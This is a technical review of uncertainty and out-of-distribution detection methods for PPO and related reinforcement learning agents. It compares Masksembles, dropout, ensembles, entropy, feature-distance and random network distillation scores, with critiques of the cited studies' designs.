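Disagreement scores need several sub-models, but a standard PPO agent has only one actor and one critic. Bykovets and colleagues compared four ways to get multiple predictions: Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect, ensembles and Masksembles. They trained PPO agents with each method in eight environments, then measured how much reward the agents earned and how well disagreement between the predictions detected unfamiliar states. Masksembles did best overall, but its agents usually earned less reward than plain PPO agents, and the study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the lead came from better uncertainty estimates.

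### Four ways to get several predictions

Dropout sets the output of each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$ and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate. It was designed to reduce overfitting, and engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network several times, with a new random mask each time. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty score. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes each pass as one member of an implicit ensemble, and notes that the method often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the dropout rate.

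The spread also depends on the size of the network's activations, which need not reflect how much data it has seen. Take a critic whose prediction is the sum of contributions $c_i$ from its last hidden units, with dropout on those units only. The variance of the prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

At $p=0.1$, 100 units that contribute 1 each give an average prediction of 100 and a standard deviation of 3.3. If the same units contribute only 0.3 each in an unfamiliar state, the average prediction is 30 and the standard deviation is 1.0, so the unfamiliar state gets the lower uncertainty score.

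DropConnect sets random weights to zero, while dropout sets whole units to zero. *probly* (2026) uses 100 passes per input for both methods. Bykovets and colleagues used only 4, to match the number of masks in Masksembles. If the predictions are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 4 random passes is typically off by about 40%, compared with 7% for 100 passes. That noise moves a detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but would not by itself push it below 0.5.

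An ensemble consists of complete networks with different initial weights. Bykovets and colleagues used four actors and four critics for the robot tasks, and four full image-processing networks for the Atari games. Nothing forces the members to resemble each other, but training and running them takes about four times as much computation.

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) describes a method between dropout and ensembles. It draws a small set of masks before training and keeps them fixed, so each mask defines a sub-model inside one network. The user chooses the number of masks $N$, the number of active units in each mask $M$, and a scale $S$. The algorithm starts with $N$ lists of $M\times S$ zeros, changes $M$ random entries in each list to ones, and deletes any position that is zero in every list.

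The scale controls how much the sub-models share. Two masks have about $M/S$ active units in common and $2M-M/S$ between them, so the overlap, measured as shared units divided by all units that either mask uses, is approximately

$$\frac{M/S}{2M-M/S}=\frac{1}{2S-1}.$$

At $S=1$ all the masks are identical. The overlap falls to 33% at $S=2$ and 20% at $S=3$. A very large $S$ gives masks with almost nothing in common, as in an ensemble, while with a very large $N$ training almost never reuses a mask, as in dropout. If the layer's width stays the same, reducing the overlap also makes each sub-model smaller, because it gets only about $1/S$ of the units. With 64 units and $S=2$, each sub-model has 32.

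In supervised learning, the choice of method made little difference to detection. Durasov and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and tested whether they could use uncertainty to detect pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.94 for both Masksembles and an ensemble, 0.92 for MC dropout and 0.91 for a single network. The Masksembles model was 2.3 times the size of a single network and took 16 minutes to train, while the ensemble was 4 times the size and took 40 minutes. Durasov and colleagues suggested using Masksembles in reinforcement learning, and Bykovets and colleagues believe they were the first to do so.

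### Why diverse sub-models make training off-policy

In PPO, differences between the sub-models affect the training data because the sub-models also choose actions. With an ensemble of classifiers, the training set stays the same however much the classifiers differ.

Bykovets and colleagues divided eight parallel copies of each environment among the four sub-models and trained all four sub-models from one shared buffer. Each sub-model therefore gathers only a quarter of the data it learns from. The buffer holds only the latest rollouts, as in ordinary PPO, though they call it a replay buffer in places.

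The other three quarters are off-policy to the extent that the sub-models disagree. If sub-model A goes left with probability 0.9 and sub-model B with probability 0.3, the effective sample size of B's actions for training A is 37% of their number, compared with 96% in the earlier example of drift within one PPO iteration. Clipping can discard even more of the data. If PPO divides A's probability by B's, the ratio for going left is 3 before any update, so A gets no gradient from B's left moves when their advantage is positive.

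Reweighting the actions cannot correct for what happened after them. The advantage of B's left turn includes rewards from B's later actions, so A may learn to avoid the turn even if A would have acted well after it. Some of the states also come from routes that A would not take.

Detection therefore works better when the sub-models differ, while PPO learns best when they are similar. Bykovets and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and argue that Masksembles can balance it, because the designer can set how much the masks overlap.

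### What dropout does to PPO's updates

Dropout causes a similar mismatch within a single network. Suppose the actor gives the agent's chosen action a probability of 0.5 under one mask. If the update uses a new mask that gives the same action a probability of 0.65, the ratio is 1.3 even though no weight has changed. For a positive advantage, this exceeds the usual clip at 1.2, so the actor learns nothing from the transition.

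Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often dropout masks change an actor's behaviour. In an untrained network with four discrete actions, two random masks gave different most probable actions 18% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 60% at 0.5. Some PPO implementations stop an update once the policy has moved too far from the old one. With dropout, this rule often stopped training before the first update, so Hausknecht and Wagener had to disable it for ordinary dropout.

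Their remedy, consistent dropout, stores the mask with each transition and applies it again during the update. The justification is to treat the mask $m$ as part of the action:

$$\pi_\theta(a,m\mid s)=p(m)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m).$$

The probability of the mask doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the gradient of its logarithm is zero. This leaves only the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,m)$ with the original mask, which gives an unbiased policy gradient. Hausknecht and Wagener also tried averaging over many new masks. This is correct in theory, but the estimates were too noisy even with 100 masks.

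The table gives PPO's performance as a percentage of its performance without dropout, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Rate 0.1, new masks | Rate 0.1, stored masks | Rate 0.5, new masks | Rate 0.5, stored masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 61% | 95% | 7% | 55% |
| Hopper | 108% | 104% | 31% | 108% |
| Walker2d | 27% | 91% | 2% | 40% |

Storing the masks helped less reliably on Atari. It raised the result for Beamrider from 38% to 70% at a rate of 0.1, but lowered Breakout's from 53% to 28% at a rate of 0.5.

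Bykovets and colleagues submitted their paper in October 2022, eight months after Hausknecht and Wagener's, but do not cite it. They describe using a new random mask for every prediction and do not mention storing masks. Their dropout agents earned 66% of plain PPO's reward on HalfCheetah and 22% on Walker2d, close to the 61% and 27% that Hausknecht and Wagener found with new masks at a dropout rate of 0.1. These similar results suggest that Bykovets and colleagues' agents may have lost reward to a training fault that storing the masks is known to fix, though the match could be a coincidence because the two studies used different settings.

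Leaving dropout on after training can also lower reward. When Hausknecht and Wagener switched it off for evaluation, the scores of agents trained with stored masks rose by an average of 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5. An agent could avoid this loss by choosing its actions with the full network and using masked passes only to compute the uncertainty score.

Dropout in the critic alone doesn't disturb the probability ratios, because the critic isn't used to compute them. In *Bayesian Policy Gradients via Alpha Divergence Dropout Inference*, Henderson, Doan and colleagues (2017) trained a PPO critic with dropout and a modified loss, and averaged its predictions over several masks. Over ten seeds, the average return rose from 2,342 to 2,608 on Hopper, from 2,155 to 2,790 on HalfCheetah and from 3,165 to 3,593 on Walker2d. These returns show that a critic can have dropout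 without harming the policy, but the paper did not test whether the spread of the predictions detected unfamiliar states.

### The environments and the unfamiliar states

Bykovets and colleagues used four robot tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo (HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Swimmer) and four Atari games (Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Berzerk and Space Invaders). For every method, they ran the trained agents in the normal environment and labelled the states the agents visited as in-distribution.

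For the robots, the OOD states were those the agent reached while acting in simulations with altered physics. The alterations included gravity between 0.5 and 4 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8), wind, friction coefficients from 0.1 to 50, and body parts enlarged by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Each configuration combined a random selection of these.

The paper's main text and appendix describe this procedure differently. According to the main text, the agent acted for 100 steps in each of 50 configurations, but the appendix describes 5 configurations and episodes of up to 500 steps, with the first 10 states of each episode removed because they might look normal. The appendix also says that the policies were "trained and executed" in the altered environments, which is probably a slip, since it would make the supposedly unfamiliar states part of training. The discrepancy in the number of configurations matters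 more, because 2,000 states from 5 altered robots provide much less independent evidence than 2,000 from 50.

For Atari, the OOD states came from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had not reached. Some of these levels have new layouts or objects. Bykovets and colleagues could start Ms. Pac-Man directly on a later level, and their trained agents played it very badly.

In Atari, the agent took the action that was most probable under the largest number of sub-models. For the robots, the agent combined the sub-models' Gaussian policies. Bykovets and colleagues measured reward over ten episodes and averaged it over three training seeds.

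### Reward and detection results

The table shows the average reward with the sub-models combined, followed in brackets by the AUROC of value uncertainty.

| Environment | Plain PPO | Masksembles | MC dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 2,674 (0.76) | 2,015 (0.40) | 652 (0.74) | 713 (0.74) |
| Ant | 5,190 | 4,885 (0.82) | 2,471 (0.31) | 1,611 (0.54) | 989 (0.17) |
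| Walker2d | 2,959 | 2,328 (0.76) | 657 (0.40) | 859 (0.65) | 129 (0.97) |
| Swimmer | 179 | 151 (0.88) | 78 (0.87) | 49 (0.62) | 26 (0.93) |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 3,524 (0.82) | 3,445 (0.81) | 3,005 (0.67) | 123 (0.51) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 1,856 (0.73) | 2,169 (0.93) | 1,697 (0.77) | 210 (0.59) |
| Berzerk | 584 | 648 (0.78) | 562 (0.57) | 638 (0.58) | 260 (0.51) |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 587 (0.58) | 707 (0.58) | 760 (0.58) | 270 (0.49) |

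Masksembles was the most consistent detector, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.88. Its policy uncertainty did about as well, from 0.58 to 0.86. Each of the other three methods fell below 0.5 on one of the two measures in at least one environment. The gaps between methods were also much wider than among the image classifiers, where the best and worst were 0.03 apart.

Value uncertainty from MC dropout did worse than chance on HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d. Bykovets and colleagues warn that such a detector is particularly dangerous, but they do not explain why dropout failed. Smaller activations in the altered simulations would produce this pattern, as in the example with 100 units, but no one has tested this explanation.

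Yet on Ms. Pac-Man, dropout earned more reward than Masksembles, and its value uncertainty was a much better detector (0.93 versus 0.73). On Seaquest, dropout's policy uncertainty scored 0.91 versus 0.79 for Masksembles, with only 2% less reward. Masksembles had the best overall record, but dropout might have been the better choice for a particular game.

The Walker2d ensemble had the highest AUROC in the table, scoring 0.97 for value uncertainty and 0.98 for policy uncertainty. This is also the least useful result, because the ensemble's reward was 129, compared with 2,959 for plain PPO. Bykovets and colleagues explain that its policy had collapsed and produced almost no variation in the familiar states. If a robot always falls in the same way, its sub-models can learn to give similar outputs for that short sequence, and almost anything else will look unusual. An AUROC is therefore weak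 evidence of an agent's reliability unless its reward is reported too.

Entropy and maximum probability, the two scores that measure the spread of the average policy, failed on Atari. Even with the best method for each, entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.53 and maximum probability between 0.49 and 0.53.

### Ensembles trained separately

The ensembles' poor rewards seem to result from the shared buffer. Bykovets and colleagues tested this by training five PPO agents independently, then combining them four at a time. Each agent had a quarter of the usual number of environment steps but made four times as many passes over its data.

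| Environment | Reward with one random member | Reward with members combined | AUROC, value | AUROC, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 445 | 436 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Swimmer | 171 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,474 | 1,089 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Space Invaders | 434 | 402 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

On Swimmer, a single independent member earned 171, nearly as much as plain PPO, while a single member of the shared-buffer ensemble earned 15. The independent agents had also learned more in the other three environments. This supports Bykovets and colleagues' explanation that training on each other's data stopped the sub-models from converging. The extra passes over the data may have helped as well.

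The independent agents performed much worse when combined. On Swimmer, the reward dropped from 171 to 0.4 because each agent had learned its own way of swimming, and their average was not a usable movement. The critics' disagreement was worse than chance in all four environments, as expected, since each critic had learned the value of a different policy.

The description of this experiment names HalfCheetah as one of the tasks, but the result tables list Walker2d. It also gives each Atari agent 3 or 4 million steps as its quarter share, although the settings for the main comparison list 1 million steps in total. The five combinations are not independent tests, since any two share three agents.

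### The search over 190 configurations

Most settings in the main comparison came from a public library, where they had been tuned for plain PPO. To check whether this had put the other methods at a disadvantage, Bykovets and colleagues sampled 190 configurations for each method on each of the four robot tasks. They varied settings such as the learning rate, network size, number of masks and dropout rate, and looked for configurations that did well on both reward and detection.

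Masksembles had the largest number of good configurations, and its best ones often came close to plain PPO's reward. Some dropout and DropConnect agents also earned high rewards but detected OOD states less well. Ensembles rarely learned good policies, though some detected OOD states well. When Bykovets and colleagues doubled the network width on Ant from 64 to 128 units, only the Masksembles agents improved. They suggest that the extra units made up for those that each mask switches off.

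In the search, increasing diversity by adding sub-models clearly improved the AUROC of Masksembles and ensembles, while the reward stayed level or fell slightly. Bykovets and colleagues suggest that the reward may fall because each sub-model then contributes a smaller share of the training data and, in Masksembles, also has fewer active units. Raising the dropout rate did not noticeably improve detection and generally lowered the reward.

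The search used an easier detection test than the main comparison. The OOD states were ordinary observations with random noise added, up to twice the normal standard deviation of each input. Bykovets and colleagues chose this test because it took little compute, and they acknowledge that such states are more obviously unusual. They had decided against noise for the Atari benchmark after a trial on Seaquest, where even black or white frames did not reliably raise the uncertainty. A configuration that did well in the search might therefore do worse under altered gravity.

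Choosing the best of 190 runs also favours lucky ones, because each configuration was run only once. Masksembles' good results across many configurations are better evidence than its best result, but they may not extend to other algorithms. Bykovets and colleagues repeated the search on HalfCheetah with trust region policy optimization and A2C, a simpler on-policy method without PPO's clipping. Masksembles still had the highest reward, with a large variance, but no clear advantage in detection.

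### Does Masksembles preserve reward?

In the main results of Bykovets and colleagues, Masksembles earned less reward than plain PPO in seven of the eight environments, from 6% less on Ant to 32% less on Space Invaders. It earned 11% more on Berzerk. They say in their abstract that Masksembles matches the performance of the original agents, which fits the best configurations from their search better than it fits the main comparison.

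Some of the loss came from combining the sub-models. When a single random sub-model chose the actions, Masksembles earned 5,746 on Ant, 11% more than plain PPO, and its loss on Space Invaders shrank to 11%. It still earned less than plain PPO in six environments. The reward table doesn't report the variation between the three seeds, so differences of 5% or 10% may be due to chance.

The main comparison also provides little evidence of a general trade-off between reward and detection. Masksembles beat dropout on both reward and detection in HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d. The ensembles had the most diverse sub-models and the lowest rewards, but their detection was inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.97. Adding sub-models within the same method gives better evidence for the trade-off, although it reduced reward only slightly.

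### Problems with the comparison

On HalfCheetah, the Masksembles layers had 384 units, while the other methods' layers had 256. Bykovets and colleagues chose the larger size because it helped Masksembles but not the other methods. One argument for this is that masks shrink each sub-model. At $S=1.5$, each one uses only 256 of a layer's 384 units. But the larger layers compensated for a weakness of Masksembles, while dropout apparently did not get the stored masks that might have fixed its own weakness.

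Each agent's detection test also used different states. The familiar states came from the agent's own policy, and for the robots the OOD states did too. An agent that walks well has a much wider range of familiar states than one that falls over at once. Differences in AUROC therefore reflect the whole agent, not just its uncertainty estimates. To compare the estimates alone, one could attach each kind of critic to the same trained actor and score them all on the same states.

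The labels depend on where a state came from, not on whether it is unusual. An Ant in weaker gravity can have the same joint angles and speeds as one in normal gravity, particularly early in an episode. If 40% of the states labelled OOD were indistinguishable from familiar ones, a detector that ranked all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.8. Some of the lower scores may therefore be due more to the labels than to the method.

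A detector can also score well for the wrong reason when states are labeled by their source. Under the main text's procedure, all the OOD robot states come from the first 100 steps of an episode, while the familiar states come from ordinary runs that can last much longer. Since the critics for Ant disagreed most at the start of normal episodes, they could have scored above chance just by responding to the time step. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) documents a similar drift in the prediction error of a learned model of the environment, which changes with the phase of the episode even when nothing is wrong. The remedy is to compare altered and unaltered runs at the same point in the episode.

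On Atari, the OOD states differ from the familiar ones in both the level and the player, who is a person instead of the agent. A person moves to parts of the screen that the agent avoids and usually has a higher score on display. In Berzerk, some advanced levels have the same layout as early ones and differ only in the score and the positions of the characters. A detector that reacted to the digits in the score would be counted as recognizing a new level. Recordings of people playing the early levels would have shown how much of the AUROC came from such differences.

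### Later comparisons

No direct replication of the study appears to have been published by October 2026. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later comparison in PPO. It tested MC dropout and ensembles, but not Masksembles, in a simulated robot trained to move among pedestrians.

They changed PPO so that the standard deviation of the Gaussian policy depends on the observation. This made training unstable, so they capped the variance and added a loss that pulls it towards a target, increasingly strongly as training goes on. With several sub-models, they could then estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They left dropout out of the critic to keep its targets stable, and used a higher dropout rate during testing than during training.

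Dropout did better than the ensemble. It reacted more strongly to disturbances, and the type of uncertainty it estimated matched the type of disturbance better. Flögel and colleagues trained their ensemble members separately, which had also worked badly for Bykovets and colleagues. Dropout's good result is harder to explain, because it scored poorly on the MuJoCo tasks. The difference may come from the higher dropout rate in testing, the observation-dependent variance, or the different task. The result shows at least that dropout's failure on HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d does not hold for PPO in general.

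Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, get diverse critics in another way, by training an ensemble on stored data from a normal simulation and a second dataset from a simulation with randomized physics. Each critic fits its targets as usual on the normal data, while an extra loss term pushes its predictions away from its own target on the randomized data. The critics should therefore agree in the normal simulation and disagree outside it. If they also disagree on a small sample of data from where the robot will be used, training continues with a wider range of physics. Danesh and colleagues report reliable OOD detection on MuJoCo tasks and a four-legged robot.

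This approach separates the diversity of the critics from the choice of actions, but it does not test PPO, because the critics learn from stored datasets. It also requires examples of altered physics during training, unlike the methods that Bykovets and colleagues compared. A PPO agent could achieve the same separation with one actor and several critics, since only the actor determines which states the agent visits. The critics could then differ without making the actor's data off-policy, although their errors would still affect the advantages. Bykovets and colleagues could have tested this design in their robot tasks, where the actor and critic had separate networks, but all their methods used several actors as well as several critics.

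## Tests of action entropy, feature distance and novelty scores

An ordinary PPO agent, which has a single actor and no sub-models, can use three OOD scores. Action entropy is computed directly from the agent's output. Feature distance compares activations inside the agent's network with those recorded in familiar states. Random network distillation uses the prediction error of a separate network. In PPO tests, entropy detected new game levels only weakly and became less reliable with training. Feature distance did well on Atari, though its false alarm rate did not always match the intended one. The tests of random network distillation as a detector used other kinds of agent.

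### Entropy on new CoinRun levels

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested entropy in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past pits and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 PPO agents for 2.5 million steps each, giving every agent its own four levels. They kept only the eight agents whose return had reached the maximum of 10, since nobody would deploy the others. States from an agent's four training levels counted as in-distribution and states from newly generated levels as OOD. The test set contained about 10,000 of each.

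They saved each policy after the first and last of its 150 updates and used each version's entropy as an OOD score. For comparison, they fitted three separate detectors to about 20,000 other states from the training levels. One was an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an image, with the reconstruction error as the score. The other two, SO-GAAL and MO-GAAL, learn to tell familiar states from artificial outliers, which SO-GAAL produces with one generator network and MO-GAAL with several.

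| Detector | Median AUROC over eight agents |
|---|---|
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 |
| MO-GAAL | 0.65 |
| Entropy after the last update | 0.63 |

Entropy after the first update scored between 0.71 and 0.78 in all eight cases. After the last update the range was 0.52 to 0.76, so for some finished agents entropy was little better than chance. The fitted detectors used default settings, and tuning might have improved them. The medians also don't show that, for one agent, the autoencoder could detect more than 40% of the OOD states with no false alarms.

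Sedlmeier and colleagues regard the fall in entropy during training as confirmation of their hypothesis, but the hypothesis also requires entropy to stay higher in unfamiliar states. If entropy had fallen only in familiar states, the AUROC would have risen. The AUROC fell, so the trained agents had probably become more decisive in many of the new levels too.

The early result is also unexpected under the hypothesis, because an agent has trained on only about 17,000 steps by its first update and still acts almost at random. Its entropy can therefore differ only slightly between states. Small differences are enough for the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's image-processing layers first learn general features of the environment, which help to separate old levels from new ones, and that later training concentrates on features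 that matter for collecting the coin. They did not test this explanation. They also did not score the untrained networks, which would have shown how much the first update contributed.

An agent may also have low entropy on a new level because it can handle that level. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how the score behaves when a policy generalizes, and they do not report how well their agents played the new levels. Broad generalization is unlikely with only four training levels, but if a detector failed to flag only the levels an agent could play, its errors would be less worrying than its AUROC suggests.

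One could keep the first version of the policy just to compute the score, which would require one extra network. The evidence for doing so comes from eight agents in one game. Entropy performed poorly for finished agents in both studies, since it was also close to chance on Atari in the comparison by Bykovets and colleagues.

### What training does to entropy in language models

Newer measurements of how training changes entropy come mostly from language models, and most of them use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes the advantage of answer $i$ from their rewards:

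$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Entropy usually collapses under GRPO. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that without countermeasures, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. By the end of training, its average entropy per token had fallen from 0.37 to 0.12 with one update per batch, and to about 0.02 with two or four.

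Jin and colleagues reversed this by raising the clip's upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Entropy then ended at 0.54, higher than before training. The limit mainly restrains rare tokens. At 1.2, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one round of updates, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 44% with the higher limit and 45% with the limit of 1.2, so two models of similar ability had very different entropies. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that PPO's clipping bounds the change in entropy, and that the clipping rules of two newer methods, DAPO and GSPO, implicitly preserve entropy. An entropy threshold chosen for one training recipe may therefore be useless for another.

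Jin and colleagues also measured entropy on the prompts themselves. During GRPO training, it fell more on competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than on instruction-following prompts, which did not. This is closer to what Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected, but it doesn't show that entropy can detect unfamiliar prompts, because Jin and colleagues measured each drop relative to its own starting point. If entropy fell from 2.0 to 1.0 on familiar prompts and from 1.0 to 0.8 on unfamiliar ones, the familiar prompts would still have higher entropy. Prompt entropy was also almost unrelated to whether the model answered correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 over three mathematics benchmarks.

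Low entropy matters more when a model is also confident in its wrong answers. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between them narrowed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar change in an 8-billion-parameter model, also trained with GRPO. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

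These results may not carry over to PPO itself. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared the two algorithms on a task with random outcomes. They trained a language model to state the probability that disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the observed result. They also simulated the task with known probabilities and a much simpler model. The table shows the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

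| Algorithm | Simulated data | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |

Clipping made no difference, even with a much tighter limit in the simulation. The division by the standard deviation was at fault. Suppose the true probability is 80% and half of the sampled answers are "80%" and half "99%". If the event happens, "99%" earns 0.21 more. If it doesn't, "99%" earns 3.00 less. On average "99%" is worse by 0.43, since

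$$0.8\times0.21-0.2\times3.00=-0.43.$$

GRPO scores all the answers against one observed outcome and rescales their rewards, so the two answers' rewards end up 2 standard deviations apart whichever outcome occurs. The average difference becomes $0.8\times2-0.2\times2=+1.2$, so training favours the overconfident answer.

PPO's good calibration in this test refers to the probability the model writes down, not the entropy of its actions. A model can choose the token "70" with near certainty, so its action entropy is low, and still be right that the chance is 70%. The reward in this test is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. Robot controllers and game-playing agents normally don't state probabilities or receive a reward of this kind.

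### Distance in the network's feature space

The action probabilities contain only a small part of what the network computes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the activations of the layer before the output. The method adapts a detector for image classifiers, treating the agent's actions as class labels.

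One runs the trained PPO agent in familiar states and records a vector of $d$ features, $f(s)$, for each state, together with the action. The states are then grouped by action, and each group $a$ gets its own Gaussian, with mean $\mu_a$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_a$. For a new state, the squared Mahalanobis distance to each Gaussian is

$$D_a(s)=(f(s)-\mu_a)^{\top}\,\Sigma_a^{-1}\,(f(s)-\mu_a),$$

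and the OOD score is the distance to the nearest one, $M(s)=\min_a D_a(s)$.

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. Suppose a Gaussian has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A state 4 units from the mean in the first feature has a squared distance of 16. A state 20 units from the mean in the second has a squared distance of only 4, because that feature varies more.

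If the features in a group are Gaussian, the squared distance of a state to its own group's Gaussian follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. This distribution can be used to set a threshold without any OOD examples. For two features, 5% of familiar states exceed 5.99, so with that threshold the state at 16 triggers an alarm and the state at 4 does not.

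Zhang, Sun and colleagues apply this threshold to $M(s)$ and assert in an appendix that the minimum is chi-squared too. In general it is not. The minimum can never exceed the distance to the state's own Gaussian, so if $c_\alpha$ is the threshold for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$,

$$\Pr\big(M(s)>c_\alpha\big)\;\le\;\Pr\big(D_a(s)>c_\alpha\big)=\alpha.$$

The test is therefore conservative. For example, suppose there is one feature and two actions, whose Gaussians have means of 0 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The 5% threshold allows a state to be up to 1.96 from the nearest mean. A state from the first group at 2.5 is too far from its own mean but passes because it is close to the other. Almost all the remaining false alarms in this group come from states below −1.96, so the rate is 2.5% instead of 5%. The test also misses some OOD states because they land near the wrong action's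 Gaussian.

A few extreme states can distort the plain estimates of the mean and covariance. If 99 feature values have a standard deviation of 1 and one more lies 50 units from their mean, the standard deviation of all 100 is about 5. A new state 8 units from the centre would then look ordinary. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore also tested a robust Mahalanobis distance. Robust estimators of this kind typically fit the Gaussian to the most tightly clustered data and ignore the rest.

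They tested both versions on Atari games, using states with random noise, adversarial states and frames from other games as outliers. An adversarial state contains small changes to the image, calculated from the network's gradients to mislead the agent. Half of each test set was outliers, so guessing would be 50% accurate. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the plain distance reached 99.4% accuracy, while the robust distance scored 95.9% in several tests.

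These two figures can also be used to check the threshold. An accuracy of 99.4% means errors on 0.6% of all states. Even if every error was a false alarm, that is only 1.2% of the familiar half, well below 5%, as expected from a conservative test. The robust version, by contrast, scored an identical 95.9% in several tests, which suggests that it caught every outlier in them and that its only errors were false alarms. It would then raise false alarms on about 8% of familiar states, or roughly one every second for an agent that acts 15 times a second.

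Taking the minimum can only lower the false alarm rate, so the excess probably comes from the fitted Gaussians. Long-tailed features would produce it, because a robust estimator that ignores the tails underestimates how far familiar states spread. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the published version of the work, adds a variant that uses conformal inference instead of assuming a Gaussian. This variant sets the threshold from the scores of familiar states held back from the fit. With 1,000 such states, the 951st lowest score gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This guarantee requires the held-back and new states to be interchangeable, but successive states from a few episodes are not.

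The results also depend on the choice of outliers. A frame from another Atari game usually looks nothing like the game the agent was trained on, whereas a new CoinRun level has the same kinds of objects in a different arrangement. The adversarial test assumes an attacker who can edit the agent's observations directly and compute gradients through its network. If that attacker also knew about the detector, they could look for changes that keep the distance small.

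A well-trained PPO actor may almost never choose some actions, which leaves few states from which to fit their Gaussians. With 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and it cannot be inverted if an action's group has fewer than 513 states. Reducing the number of features or adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal avoids this failure, but the distance then depends on that choice. Continuous actions do not divide the states into groups, so a robot controller would need a single Gaussian or another way to divide them.

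### Random network distillation

A more direct approach is to train a network whose only job is to do well on familiar observations. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, a 2018 paper, introduced this method to help agents find new states. It uses a target network $f$, with random weights that never change, and a predictor network $\hat f$ that learns to reproduce the target's output. The score for a state is the squared error

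$$e(s)=\lVert \hat f(s)-f(s)\rVert^2.$$

The target's output is arbitrary and only gives the predictor something to learn about each observation. The predictor should learn it best where it has had the most training. The 2018 paper tested this with images of digits. It trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit, then measured the error on new images of that other digit. The error was lower when the training set had included more examples of that digit.

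In PPO, the predictor can train on the observations in each batch, alongside the actor and critic. If its error is used only as an OOD score, it doesn't affect what the agent learns. If the error is added to the reward as an exploration bonus, it changes the policy and therefore which states count as visited. Random rewards can increase disagreement between critics, but they don't raise this score because the target's output for a given observation is always the same.

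What counts as "familiar" also depends on the predictor's training data. In the earlier example, the agent took route A about 4,100 times before it switched to route B. A predictor trained throughout would have seen A many times, although it may have forgotten some of what it learned. This approximates the seen set. A fresh predictor trained only on states from the finished policy would have seen A rarely or never, which approximates the visited set. In either case, the predictor's training has to stop when the agent goes into use. Otherwise the predictor will learn each new situation and the novelty score will fall, even if the actor hasn't learned to handle it.

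A low error also does not guarantee that a state is familiar, because the predictor could learn the target too well. The 2018 paper raises the objection that a powerful enough optimizer might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, for instance an exact copy of it. Suppose the target is $2x_1+3x_2$ and the predictor is linear, with both weights starting at zero. If $x_2$ is always 0 in training, the predictor learns only the first weight, and its squared error at $(0,1)$ is 9. If both inputs vary, even within a tiny range, the predictor learns both weights exactly, and its error is zero even at $(100,100)$, far from its training data. Deep networks are not linear and rarely copy the target so completely, and the digit test shows that the error can remain informative.

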